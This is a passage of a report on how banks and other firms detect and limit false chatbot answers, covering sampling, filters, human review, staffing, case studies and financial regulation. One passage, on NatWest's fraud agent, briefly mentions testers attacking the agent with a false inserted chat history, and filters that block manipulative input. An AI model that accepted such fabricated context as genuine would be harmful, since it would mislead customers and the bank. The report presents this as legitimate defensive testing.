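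Changing the chatbot's model can have the same effect because a judge may be worse at spotting one model's mistakes than another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how well judges tell right answers from wrong ones using recall plus specificity minus one, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 when grading a Qwen model but only 0.09 when grading a Gemma model. Using the same correction for both models could make the worse one appear better with high statistical confidence. A bank should therefore collect new human labels before it compares a new model with the old one.

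Between major changes, a steady random sample can reveal gradual drift in the error rate, but small samples detect only large shifts. Dobi and colleagues give a planning rule for comparing one week with another. By that rule, a bank that checked 500 random answers a day would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 2% to about 2.9%. It could easily miss a rise to 2.3%, which would mean 150 more false answers a day.

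Frequent checks also create false alarms. If a bank tests for a rise every week, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is about 93%. Merad and colleagues' software uses wider limits that keep the total chance of a false alarm below a chosen level, however often the bank checks. With wider limits, though, the bank may take longer to notice a real problem.

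When an alarm goes off, the bank should find out whether the answers or the labels changed. Pinterest's team grades the same items again and has experts examine the ones that most affect the estimate. It also uses the same version of the judge where possible and regularly has people check a random part of the sample.

### What complaints can't reveal

Complaints cost nothing to collect, but they miss every error that customers don't notice. If one in ten of the 320 customers who receive a false answer each day notices, and one in ten of those complains, the bank would receive about three complaints a day. If complaints doubled, the bank could not tell from them alone whether errors had become more common or customers had become more willing to report them.

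Some errors are also more likely to produce complaints than others. Customers notice an unexpected charge more easily than an offer the chatbot never mentioned. Customers who struggle with the bank's language may complain less, which would hide errors in the groups that are hardest to sample. Pinterest found only a weak correlation between users' reports and its measured rates of harmful content.

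Complaints are still useful for finding kinds of error that nobody thought to test for, and for learning how much harm those errors did. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority took a similar view in its July 2026 review of how firms monitor customer outcomes. According to Regulation Tomorrow, the stronger firms used complaints as one of several indicators, while many others relied on measures that reveal harm only after it has happened.

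## How do banks and other firms combine filters and reviewers?

Banks describe their controls more readily than they publish results. NatWest, Bank of America, ClearBank and the payments firm Klarna have all described systems that answer customers or help staff do so, but none of these accounts includes a figure for false answers. Ryt Bank's hallucination rate, which comes from its own logs, is a rare exception. Firms choose what to publish, so public accounts probably overrepresent projects that went well.

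### A triage agent for fraud reports

One of the fullest accounts, *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), describes a chat agent with a narrow task. NatWest's researchers built it for customers who report fraud or dispute a payment. The agent asks questions, summarises the facts and classes the case as fraud, a scam, a dispute or inconclusive, so that the right specialist team can take it on.

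A commercial language model runs the conversation. Its instructions set out the bank's policies, the order of the questions and a list of things it must not do. Three further checks surround it:

- Input filters screen the customer's messages. One from Amazon's cloud business stops harmful or manipulative text, and NatWest's own rules block requests for products, questions about the bank's internal processes and any message that isn't in English.
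- A second agent, also based on a language model, looks for reasons to end the chat, such as a customer who wants to stop or seems vulnerable. It then directs the customer to a better route, such as a specialist team's phone line.
- Output filters check the agent's replies, partly for hallucinations.

Nobody approves individual replies, so people checked the agent in advance. In three rounds of tests, the bank's experts played customers and gave yes-or-no ratings on ten qualities, including factual accuracy, compliance and empathy. Other testers tried to break the agent, for example by inserting a false chat history. The researchers also had language models play about 3,000 customers, using transcripts of real phone calls and the records of each case.

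| What the researchers tested | Result |
|---|---|
| Classing simulated cases | 20.0% to 30.6% better than the bank's old phone menu, depending on the model |
| Classing cases in the experts' chats | 16.0% better than the old menu |
| Spotting when to hand over | Precision and recall above 90% |
| Input filters, on manipulation and hate speech | Over 98% accurate |
| Output filters, on hallucinations | Over 95% accurate |
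| Model judge's agreement with experts on facts and compliance | From the high 70s to 92% |
| Model judge's agreement with experts on empathy and frustration | About 60% |

The gains are hard to interpret because the researchers do not report the phone menu's accuracy. If the menu was right in 60% of cases, a gain of 30.6% could mean that the agent was right in 78% (a proportional gain) or 91% (a gain in percentage points). The smaller gain in the experts' chats suggests that simulated customers may be easier to deal with than people.

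If only 2% of live replies contained a hallucination, an output filter that correctly classified 95% of good replies and 95% of bad ones would still be wrong about 72% of the time when it flagged a reply.

At a recall of 90% for handovers, up to one in ten customers who need a person would stay with the agent. The researchers measured recall with set trigger phrases, and a frightened customer may not use any of them. The rule against other languages could also exclude people who struggle to describe a fraud in English. A safer rule would pass those customers to staff instead of rejecting their messages.

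The judge was GPT-4.1, one of the models the researchers also tested as the agent, so it may have shared some of the errors it was supposed to find. On empathy and frustration, it agreed with the experts 60% of the time, not far above the 50% that random guessing would give on yes-or-no ratings. Atreya and colleagues accept that people may need to check emotionally sensitive cases. They describe the agent as deployed but report only test results, so people outside the bank can't tell how it treats real fraud victims.

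### Trials in Hong Kong

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority, the city's banking regulator, lets banks test generative AI under supervision in what it calls a sandbox. The first round covered 15 projects at ten banks. The regulator's *Responsible Innovation with GenA.I. in the Banking Industry* describes what the banks tried.

One bank built a chatbot that answers product questions in English, Traditional Chinese and Simplified Chinese. Staff copied the source material from the bank's website by hand because they thought automatic copying might introduce errors or irrelevant text. A small trial model then did better in some languages than in others, so the bank generated matching Chinese versions of all its English training examples. Tests with new questions revealed gaps in the model's knowledge, and the bank added examples to fill them. It also used language models to suggest other ways customers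 might phrase each question, and experts reviewed the suggestions.

In this project, people mainly checked the model's training data. That work grows with the number of products and languages, not the number of customers. But a model that learned a fee in training will keep stating it after the fee changes, until the bank retrains the model or gives it current documents.

Another bank relied more on instructing its website chatbot to consult a store of documents before every answer, decline questions outside a defined scope and check that its answer matched the documents. If that check exists only as an instruction, the same model writes and checks the answer, and may well repeat its mistake. The banks generally found that instructions alone did not produce consistently good answers.

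A third bank noticed that its model confused product names and values, so it trained the model to write placeholders, which other software replaced with current entries from a database. For the mortgage in the earlier examples, the model would write "The charge is [early repayment charge]", and the software would insert 3%. This should prevent most invented and outdated figures, provided the database is current. The model could still choose the wrong placeholder or leave out the free allowance.

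Speed affected the choice of model. One bank found that a 14-billion-parameter model answered in about half the time of a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family, with about 80% of the larger model's performance. The smaller model would leave more time to run a filter before the customer loses patience, but it would probably also make more errors for the filter to catch.

How the banks use human review is less clear. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority lists escalating low-confidence answers to staff among the banks' safeguards against misinformation, but gives no figures for how many answers staff would receive or how many errors they would find. It describes one such arrangement in more detail. A bank used a model in a money-laundering check to decide whether a news item or record concerned a particular customer. The model was poor at detecting when it had too little information to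 decide, so the bank set an uncertainty threshold, sent cases above it to compliance experts and used their decisions to improve the model.

One bank also tested for bias by writing pairs of questions that differed only in the customer's gender, race, age, nationality or income. It collected more than 500 results. Before scoring, it replaced mentions of these details in the answers with placeholders, so that the scores would depend on the rest of the text. It then compared the answers' wording, meaning, clarity and tone.

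This design is sensible, but comparing wording could miss a serious difference. "The charge is 3%" and "The charge is 2%" share nearly all their words, and software that compares meanings may also rate them as similar. A bank would also need to compare the facts in the answers. In its account, the regulator does not say whether any group received worse answers.

One proposed remedy, a filter that rewrites questions before they reach the chatbot, could introduce its own bias. "Is this product suitable for an elderly retiree?" might become a question about someone with a fixed income and a low tolerance for risk, though the customer mentioned neither. This adds the assumption that older people avoid risk, and it removes the customer's age even where age matters, such as for a product that locks money away for 20 years.

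The Authority suggests that banks measure a chatbot's hallucination rate, but it does not publish one for the trials. It reports that users rated 86% of outputs favourably, across uses as different as credit assessments and reports on suspicious transactions. Users may have given these ratings without checking the facts.

### Recommended controls and tested ones

The handbook from the Association of Banks in Singapore covers similar topics but consists of recommendations. It draws on ten banks' experience with more than 30 uses of generative AI, which the banks grouped into seven categories such as translation, coding and knowledge search. For each category, the handbook identifies the main risks and matches them to controls, including red teaming, better instructions, content filters and tools that verify an answer or check its relevance. It also lists the risk that people have no way to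 give feedback or seek redress after a harmful answer.

The handbook's advice carries some weight because it comes from people who run such systems. But its two worked examples cover summarising documents and writing computer code, where an employee normally sees the output first and can correct it. A bank that applied the same controls to a customer chatbot would have to test them again, because a customer may act on an answer before an employee reads it.

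In *Safeguarding generative AI use cases in a regulated fintech banking API*, ClearBank, a British bank that provides accounts and payments to other financial firms, describes three uses of language models: monitoring clients' enquiries and complaints, reviewing internal policies and screening new clients. The bank tracks whether the software finds the right documents, whether the answers are correct, and how often they contain hallucinations or toxic language. Subject experts report errors and biases to the person responsible for the system, who can adjust the model or correct its source documents.

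ClearBank says that a human is always in the loop "when evaluating answers". This could mean that a person approves each answer before anyone uses it, or that people grade answers to measure how well the system works. Grading is much cheaper, but it protects only later users. The bank gives no error rates or staff numbers that would help a reader tell which it means.

Because ClearBank runs the models on its own computers, it could also use probes, though its account doesn't mention them.

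### Three designs compared

Most arrangements follow one of three designs. The chatbot gives only answers that staff have approved in advance, generates answers that go straight to the customer if they pass a filter, or drafts answers for an employee to approve.

Bank of America's Erica is the clearest example of the first design. Klarna, a Swedish payments firm, appears to use the second. Its 2024 announcement, which FF News reprinted as *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*, describes an assistant that runs on OpenAI's technology and deals with customers directly, but it does not describe any filters.

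The third design is the hardest to find. Bank of America's EricaAssist comes close. It summarises why the customer is calling, gathers the relevant information and recommends next steps, and the employee on the call decides what to say. However, it supplies guidance more than a finished draft.

The table shows what the firms and the press have reported about each example.

| | Approved answers: Erica | Generated answers: Klarna | Help for staff: EricaAssist |
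|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | No error rate published | Repeat enquiries down 25%; no error rate published | No error rate published |
| Coverage | "More than 98%" of users find what they need; the corporate version settles about 43% of enquiries | Two thirds of customer service chats in the first month | Over 18,000 employees use it |
| Speed | No comparison published | Under 2 minutes to finish, compared with 11 before | Guidance in under 3 seconds; calls nearly a minute shorter |
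| Cost or savings | The work of 11,000 people; the bank won't disclose the cost | About $60 million saved by late 2025 | No figure published |

None of the figures measures false answers. Bank of America does not explain how it knows that 98% of Erica's users find what they need, and a user who finds an outdated fee may be counted among them. The more than 58 million monthly interactions also don't show how many questions Erica answers. According to American Banker, only about 40% of visits start with a typed question. In the rest, customers look at alerts and summaries Erica has prepared, such as a notice that a subscription price has gone up.

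Klarna presented the 25% fall in repeat enquiries as a sign that its assistant was more accurate than its staff. That could be the reason, since customers with unsolved problems often come back, but repeat enquiries also fall when more customers believe false answers or give up. Klarna also reported that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with people. If the assistant received the easier questions, it should have scored higher than the staff if it was as good as they were.

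Shorter calls with EricaAssist are equally ambiguous. Employees may be finding the right procedure sooner, or they may be reading out the tool's suggestions without checking them. They have little time to look up the source while a customer waits. The bank could find out which is happening by checking a random sample of calls from before and after it introduced the tool.

Some of Bank of America's tests come closer to having a person approve drafts. Merrill, its wealth management arm, is testing generated answers for its own staff on complicated subjects such as a dead client's account, which existing guidance covers in a six-page presentation. American Banker reports that a person will still review and approve the content. If staff reuse a summary once it is approved, it becomes part of an approved library and the review work no longer grows with each question, but someone has to check every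 summary if each client's case needs a new one.

A rough calculation shows how much coverage affects staff time. Suppose the example bank receives 50,000 questions a day and can use either an approved library or a model that generates answers. The library settles 43% of the questions, as Bank of America's corporate chatbot does, and the model settles 86%, about the same share as at the credit union that Katerenchuk and colleagues studied. Employees spend six minutes on each remaining question. As before, 2% of the generated answers are false, the filter catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones, and reviewers spend three minutes on each answer and catch 85% of the false ones they see.

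| Design | Questions that staff answer | Answers that staff review | Staff needed | False chatbot answers that reach customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved answers only | 28,500 | 0 | 407 | 215 if the chatbot picks the wrong answer 1% of the time |
| Generated answers; staff take over if the filter flags one | 9,795 | 0 | 140 | 172 |
| Generated answers; staff review the flagged ones | 7,000 | 2,795 | 120 | 275 |
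| Staff approve every generated answer | 7,000 | 43,000 | 407 | 129 |

The approved library needs no reviewers during the chat, but it leaves so many questions for staff to answer that it needs as many people as approving every draft does. It would have to answer about 80% of questions to need only 140 people, as the second design does. That may be possible for a retail bank, since consumers probably ask easier questions than companies do. The comparison also leaves out the people who maintain the library or the filter.

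When an answer is flagged, an employee takes over the conversation in the second design, while a reviewer checks the answer in the third. The second design needs 20 more people, but about 100 fewer false answers reach customers each day. This assumes that employees make no mistakes when they answer questions themselves, which makes the second design look better than it is. Having reviewers approve every draft lets through the fewest errors of any design in the table, but only if the reviewers stay alert. If they caught 68% of the false answers instead of 85%, as many would reach customers as in the third design, and the bank would need more than three times the staff.

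A bank can use different designs for different subjects. It could use approved text for fees and complaints, use filtered answers for branch services and app features, and pass questions about bereavement to an employee. The chatbot would need to recognise the subject reliably, because a question about a late parent's mortgage belongs in more than one of these groups.

### Do staffing decisions reveal anything about quality?

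Klarna later moved only partly back to human support, although the change is often described as AI failing and people returning. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said in May 2025 that the firm had given too much weight to cost, and that the result was "lower quality", according to Fortune (2025). He promised to invest in human support, but the new customer service agents were freelancers, and the firm was still not replacing most employees who left.

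Klarna said its assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents in early 2024 and of 800 by the time CX Today published *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*. The figure had passed 853 by November 2025, according to CoSupport AI's *Klarna's AI Chatbot Saved a Reported $60M*, a software vendor's summary of press reports. CX Today quotes Siemiatkowski as saying that AI often handles basic tasks, such as checking a payment's status, more efficiently than people, but that complex problems still need a person.

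Klarna's hiring seems to have corrected how it divided work between its assistant and its staff. It is weak evidence about false answers, because "quality" could refer to tone, persistence or the difficulty of reaching a person. Klarna has not published a comparison of errors before and after the hiring.

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot to answer calls. The Finance Sector Union said that call volumes were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank withdrew the cuts, apologised and admitted that its assessment had been inadequate. The reversal shows that the bank misjudged how much work the bot would save. The bot may have given accurate answers without resolving callers' problems, or callers may have had more problems.

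Staff numbers affect quality indirectly. If a firm cuts staff before it knows how many conversations its chatbot will hand over, the remaining employees have a longer queue and less time to check each answer. Managers may then feel pressure to raise the filter's threshold, which would shorten the queue by letting more false answers through. A bank can avoid this by measuring handovers and errors for some months before deciding how many people it needs.

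### A failure outside finance

New York City's chatbot for business owners is a well-documented example of false answers that reached the public. The city launched it in October 2023, using Microsoft's technology, to explain the rules for running a business. In March 2024, the news site The Markup reported that the chatbot was giving answers that told people to break the law. It wrongly answered that landlords could refuse tenants who pay with housing vouchers, that employers could take a share of their workers' tips, and that shops could refuse cash. The city kept the chatbot online and added stronger warnings that its answers might be incorrect.

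A filter for offensive language would have passed all of these answers, since they were polite and sounded official. A groundedness check could have caught them if the software had retrieved the relevant law, because each answer contradicted that law. If the software had retrieved only a general page about renting or payments, the check might have marked the claim as unverifiable, and the city would have needed a rule to send such answers to a person.

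Testing before launch was the best opportunity to catch the errors. The reporters found them by asking ordinary questions, and a lawyer who knew the city's rules could have written a few hundred similar questions with correct answers. Firm rules, such as the duty to accept cash, would also suit a formal logic check or an approved answer. Reviewing a random sample after launch would have helped too, provided the reviewers knew the law well enough not to be misled by a confident reply.

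Complaints would have been a poor safeguard because the person harmed was often not the user. If a landlord turned away a tenant because of the chatbot's answer, the tenant would not have seen the chat. Banks face a similar problem when a false answer to a customer harms someone else, such as a guarantor or a joint account holder.

Warnings leave checking to users, who asked the chatbot because they did not know the answer. The warnings may lead some people to look elsewhere, but they don't reduce the number of false answers.

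### Do customers trust these arrangements?

If customers doubt a chatbot, many will also call the bank, so even accurate answers will save it little. *Consumers don't trust banks' chatbots. Can this be changed?* (Crosman, 2026) reports that experts think financial institutions still have work to do to make themselves and their chatbots credible to customers. PYMNTS's *72% of Consumers Say Personalization Shapes Where They Bank* reports that only 29% of customers were happy with the help they got from chatbots, compared with 60% for mobile apps and 57% for cash machines.

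Other surveys cover AI more broadly. In a Deloitte survey of nearly 2,600 US bank customers, 46% trusted the accuracy of banking recommendations from generative AI tools, 79% trusted information on their own bank's website, and 64% worried about hidden bias. ABA Banking Journal's *Survey finds many bank customers use gen AI, but don’t trust it* (2026) explains that the worry about bias is that the tools favour certain banks' products, which is different from treating some groups of customers worse. In Consumer Reports' *AI in Financial Services 2025 Report* (2026), 42% of Americans felt negative about the growing use of AI in financial services and 18% felt positive.

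A bank can't use these results to judge whether its own chatbot is accurate. People may distrust an accurate chatbot because an older one frustrated them, or trust an inaccurate one because it writes well. A bank that aimed only to raise trust could do harm, since a slightly suspicious customer is more likely to check a fee before paying it.

The gap in trust between AI tools and banks' websites suggests linking chatbot answers to their sources. One of the Hong Kong banks gave its chatbot a button that opens the exact paragraph behind each answer. Customers can then rely on a source that most of them already trust, and some will notice when the paragraph does not support the answer.

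## What do the law and financial regulators require?

Few laws mention chatbots. Most of a bank's duties for its chatbot come from older rules on misleading statements, discrimination and management. These rules rarely require a filter or a set number of human reviews, but they affect who bears the loss from a false answer and what the bank must be able to prove about its checks.

### Who bears the loss from a false answer?

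In the best-known case, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's chatbot in November 2022 about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page on the airline's website that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused to pay the difference.

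Moffatt took the dispute to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, Canada. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal treated the complaint as negligent misrepresentation. To win such a claim, a customer must show that the firm owed them a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that the customer reasonably relied on the statement, and that this reliance caused a loss.

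Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal understood this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the right information on the linked page. The tribunal replied that customers had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not. It ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

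The second argument probably matters more for banks that link answers to their sources, because a link to the correct policy did not protect Air Canada.

The case is a weak precedent. Business Law Today points out that it is not a court decision. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a private law mailing list, Hedley (2024) calls the case "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis. Air Canada also defended itself badly, relying on contract terms it did not submit and giving the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it used. The tribunal therefore never had to decide whether a clear disclaimer would have worked, or how much checking counts as reasonable care.

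A bank with records of its tests, its filter's recall and its regular samples could defend itself against a negligence claim better than Air Canada did. It might still lose, and a firm can break some of the rules that regulators enforce without being negligent.

### When the AI agent belongs to the customer

Several large US banks have recently written terms for a different situation, in which a customer lets another company's AI agent use their account. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) explains that, from 24 November 2026, the bank may treat requests from such an agent as if they came directly from the customer. The bank also reserves the right to block some agents.

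Under the full terms, which Colliander (2026) describes in *Bankerna*, the customer is responsible even if the agent exceeds its instructions, and the bank does not commit to checking the agent's authority or monitoring its transactions. Customers who withdraw an agent's access must keep proof and show it to the bank on request. A spokesperson explained that customers can withdraw access outside the bank's systems, where the bank cannot always see it.

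JPMorgan Chase, Citi and PNC also tightened their terms in October and November. Under Citi's terms, customers bear the loss even if someone hacks the AI tool or it leaks their login details. These terms do not apply to Citi's own AI agents.

Such terms apply only as far as the law allows. In the US, Regulation E limits a customer's liability for unauthorised electronic transfers. For a lost or stolen card, the limit is usually $50 if the customer reports the loss within two business days. But a transfer generally does not count as unauthorised if the customer gave someone access to the account and has not told the bank that this access has ended. Colliander notes that neither regulators nor courts have decided whether this exception covers access given to an AI agent.

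Banks can reasonably argue that they neither chose nor tested the agent. Bill Demchak, PNC's chief executive, wants AI developers to be responsible for accidents, according to The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026). The opposing argument is that customers are the least able to prevent or absorb the losses. California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting these losses to customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

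The two kinds of AI can be hard to separate in practice. If the mortgage lender's chatbot wrongly says that early repayment is free and the customer repays, the lender has made a false statement, as Air Canada did. If the customer's own agent misreads a correct price list and repays, terms like Wells Fargo's would put the loss on the customer. But the agent could also get the false answer from the lender's chatbot and repay within seconds, in which case the instruction would count as the customer's even though the lender made the error.

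According to Regulation Tomorrow, Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, wants the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to clarify what records firms should keep, how a customer can reach a person, and how to handle disputes in which no human took part. The Ombudsman receives very few complaints about firms' use of AI, perhaps partly because customers don't know that AI was involved.

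### Britain's duty to deliver good outcomes

The FCA's Consumer Duty, which took effect in July 2023, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. They must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and help customers pursue their financial objectives. The duty covers products, prices, and whether customers can get support and understand what the firm tells them.

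A chatbot can therefore cause a breach without stating anything untrue. If it regularly answers "The charge is 3%" and omits the free allowance, some customers may put off repayments that would have cost them nothing. It can also create a support problem by keeping a distressed customer from reaching an employee. Linklaters' *FCA shares AI themes and launches AI test service* warns that automation is risky where it removes human contact that would have helped, particularly for vulnerable customers.

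Firms must also monitor whether some groups of customers get worse outcomes than others. A bank would need samples or paired tests for each group, because an average error rate would not show these differences. The Equality Act 2010 separately requires firms to make reasonable adjustments for disabled customers. The partially sighted customer who received a scanned price list in the earlier example may have a claim under that Act.

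The Senior Managers Regime makes named executives responsible for parts of a firm's business. If the firm breaks a rule in an executive's area, the FCA can act against that executive for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The executive responsible for a chatbot should therefore know who set the filter's threshold, what evidence they used, and what happened when samples revealed errors. Buying the chatbot from a well-known vendor would probably not count as taking reasonable steps. O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* that the FCA considers it a risk to depend too heavily on these providers.

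The FCA's chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, told MPs that the regulator does not intend to "introduce prescriptive AI rules", according to BCLP's *AI Regulation in Financial Services* (2025). Broad duties, such as the Consumer Duty, can cover failures that nobody foresaw, and they don't become outdated with each new model. However, they leave firms unsure how much checking is enough. The Consumer Duty sets no maximum error rate, so a bank can't tell in advance whether a rate of 0.64% false answers, as in the earlier example, would be acceptable.

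The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills to review whether this approach would still work as AI becomes more autonomous. His report, *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), drew on 140 written submissions and concluded in July that the overall framework "remains sound". Firms wanted clearer explanations of the existing rules rather than new rules, and none argued for changing senior managers' accountability. Mills made seven recommendations, which the FCA can accept or reject.

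Mills describes five roles that a person can have alongside AI:

- An **operator** uses AI as a tool.
- A **collaborator** plans and acts together with it.
- In the **consultant** role, the AI compares options and recommends one, and the person decides.
- An **approver** authorises actions that the AI has prepared.
- An **observer** monitors AI that acts continuously within agreed limits.

The approver is a human in the loop and the observer is a human on the loop. Mills expects people to move towards the later roles, though few parts of finance will become fully autonomous. As they do, responsibility becomes harder to trace, especially when models change over time and firms depend on outside providers.

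The review also found that about 26% of people trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT or Claude for financial advice, and that few realise they would have no formal route to compensation. A customer given a false answer by a bank's chatbot may therefore be better placed to seek compensation than one given the same answer by a general-purpose tool. The FCA will review within three to six months which activities its rules should cover, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*.

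On 19 October 2026, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). The examples come from its supervision of firms, its contact with the industry and its AI testing programmes. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), which carries an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, explains that firms had found it hard to apply the existing rules to new uses of AI. A committee of MPs had recommended practical guidance by the end of the year.

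A mortgage lender could check its chatbot against each of the three areas the examples cover. For the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, it might show how often the chatbot recognises a customer in financial difficulty. For governance and accountability, it could name the executive in charge and produce the results the executive receives. For operational resilience, which is a firm's ability to keep important services running when something fails, it would need a plan for when its model provider has an outage or replaces the model.

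The examples explain existing rules and add no new ones, but they make it harder for firms to plead ignorance. Latham & Watkins expect closer scrutiny and advise firms to compare each use of AI with the examples and have evidence ready. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers expect enforcement after the regulator found failings at more than 200 firms.

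The FCA still expects people to be involved in mortgage advice. In December 2025, it reported a "strong consensus" that AI should improve the advice process but not replace advisers, according to Mortgage Solutions' *Consumer Duty and SMCR already able to manage AI advice risks* (2025). It added that complex cases still needed human judgement. Under this division of work, a chatbot could state the early repayment charge, while an adviser would help the customer decide whether to repay early.

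### American rules on deception and discrimination

US federal law bans unfair, deceptive or abusive practices in consumer finance. A statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably about something that matters to their decisions. This is close to this report's definition of a false answer. The test does not require intent or carelessness, so a bank with a good filter could still break the rule. Its checks would still reduce violations and might affect how severely a regulator responds.

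In 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator in this area, warned that banks risk breaking the law when chatbots give inaccurate answers or fail to recognise that a customer is exercising a legal right. For example, a customer who types "I never made this payment" may be starting a formal dispute. If the chatbot replies with general budgeting advice, it may cause the bank to miss a legal deadline, even though nothing in the reply is false.

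The ban remains in force, but federal supervision has weakened. In April 2025, the CFPB's leadership told staff to halve the number of examinations. State attorneys general can still bring cases, and a later administration could investigate conduct from this period, so a bank would be unwise to assume it can ignore the ban.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in any aspect of a credit transaction on grounds such as race, sex, age, religion and national origin. Rules under the Act also bar lenders from discouraging people on these grounds from applying. A chatbot could do this by giving some customers a full explanation of a loan and others only a telephone number.

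Lenders that refuse credit must also give specific reasons. In the audit by Agarwal and colleagues, one model often gave only "other" as the reason, which would not meet this requirement.

The main dispute is over unintended discrimination. Under disparate impact theory, a practice that applies equally to everyone can still be unlawful if it harms a protected group without sufficient justification. Federal agencies have been moving away from this theory since an executive order in April 2025, and that November the CFPB proposed removing it from its lending rules.

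This retreat matters particularly for chatbots because no one is likely to instruct a model to serve dialect speakers badly. If a chatbot understands their questions less well, a claim would probably depend on disparate impact. But worse answers when a customer mentions being Black or 74 look more like different treatment, which remains unlawful and does not require proof of prejudice. Paired tests that vary a stated characteristic are therefore useful evidence of different treatment, while dialect tests mostly provide evidence of unequal effects. Some state laws also cover unintended discrimination, so a bank still has legal reasons to run both kinds of test.

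Model risk is the chance of harm from a model that is wrong or that people misuse. The newest guidance on model risk, the Federal Reserve's SR 26-2 of April 2026, excludes generative AI, so banks cannot rely on it for detailed help with chatbots.

One reason to leave chatbots out of the guidance is that traditional validation compares a model's estimate with a known result, such as whether a borrower repaid, while a chatbot can answer the same question well in many ways. With this exclusion, however, a bank might have to validate the credit score behind a loan decision but not the chatbot that explains the decision. The guidance might also cover a filter that uses conventional statistics to score answers, but not the chatbot it checks.

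The bans on deception and discrimination still apply despite the gap. A bank can also use the central idea of the Federal Reserve's older 2011 guidance, "effective challenge", which means critical review by people who are competent, independent and influential enough to force changes.

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the soundness of banks, has applied its own expectations on model risk since May 2024. They do not exclude generative AI, and Addleshaw Goddard describes them as having "enforcement bite".

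### Approval before use or supervision afterwards

US brokers already follow rules that base human checks on how many people a message reaches. The rules come from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that oversees brokers under government supervision. Its Rule 2210 sorts messages into three categories.

| Category | Recipients | Human check |
|---|---|---|
| Retail communication | More than 25 retail investors within 30 days | A qualified supervisor approves it before use, with some exceptions |
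| Correspondence | 25 or fewer retail investors within 30 days | The firm supervises it and can review a risk-based selection, often afterwards |
| Institutional communication | Institutional investors only | The firm sets its own review procedures |

The logic resembles the cost rule for routing answers. Approving an advertisement before use is worth the delay because an error can mislead thousands of people. Approving every letter would be expensive, and an error in one usually affects a single customer.

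FINRA treats chatbots like other means of communication, so a message's category depends on its nature and who receives it. A prepared answer that a broker's chatbot gives to thousands of customers looks like a retail communication, so a supervisor would approve it before use. An answer that a language model writes for one customer looks more like correspondence.

The 25-investor boundary is hard to apply to generated answers. Suppose 40 customers in a month ask a broker's chatbot about the interest on borrowed money, and each gets nearly the same answer in slightly different words. Each message goes to one person, but the chatbot has in effect given more than 25 investors the same answer. A cautious firm could use approved answers for common questions and generated text only for unusual ones. It would then also be approving the answers in which an error would affect the most customers.

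Under FINRA's rules, a broker's chatbot messages must be fair and balanced and must not omit important facts, whether they are mass messages or individual ones. If the chatbot recommends an investment, the broker must also act in the customer's best interest, and accurate wording alone does not meet that duty. FINRA's rules do not cover an ordinary bank's mortgage chatbot, but the distinction between mass and individual messages would work there too.

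### Hong Kong, Singapore and the European Union

Hong Kong has some of the most direct guidance on customer chatbots. In August 2024, before its sandbox trials, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority issued a circular on generative AI and consumer protection. The regulator holds a bank's board and senior management accountable for decisions that involve generative AI. While the technology is at an early stage, it also expects a person to keep control of decision-making so that the output is accurate and not misleading.

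Under the circular, banks should also tell customers that they are using generative AI and explain its limits. Where practicable, customers should be able to opt out and ask for a person. If a bank can't offer that, it should at least let them request a review of the AI's decision. Both options require staff. If 5% of the example bank's 50,000 daily questions came from customers who opted out, and each question took six minutes, the bank would need about 36 more people.

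The circular is less clear on whether a person must approve every answer. Such a requirement would rule out most chatbots that generate answers, yet the same regulator has let banks test them. The more workable reading is that a person must control decisions that affect the customer, such as the outcome of a complaint, while the bank controls routine answers through filters, approved sources and checks on samples.

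The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed broader guidelines on AI risk in November 2025. A financial firm would keep a list of its uses of AI and rate each one by its potential impact, complexity and how much the firm relies on it. Riskier uses would need stronger controls, including tests for fairness, human oversight and monitoring after launch. A chatbot that gives branch opening hours would therefore need much weaker controls than one that handles hardship claims. The Singapore banks' own handbook takes a similar approach but has no regulatory force.

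The EU's AI Act imposes few duties on providers of ordinary customer chatbots. Since 2 August 2026, they have had to make sure that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This duty doesn't require the chatbot's answers to be accurate. A bank that commissions a chatbot and runs it under its own name usually counts as the provider.

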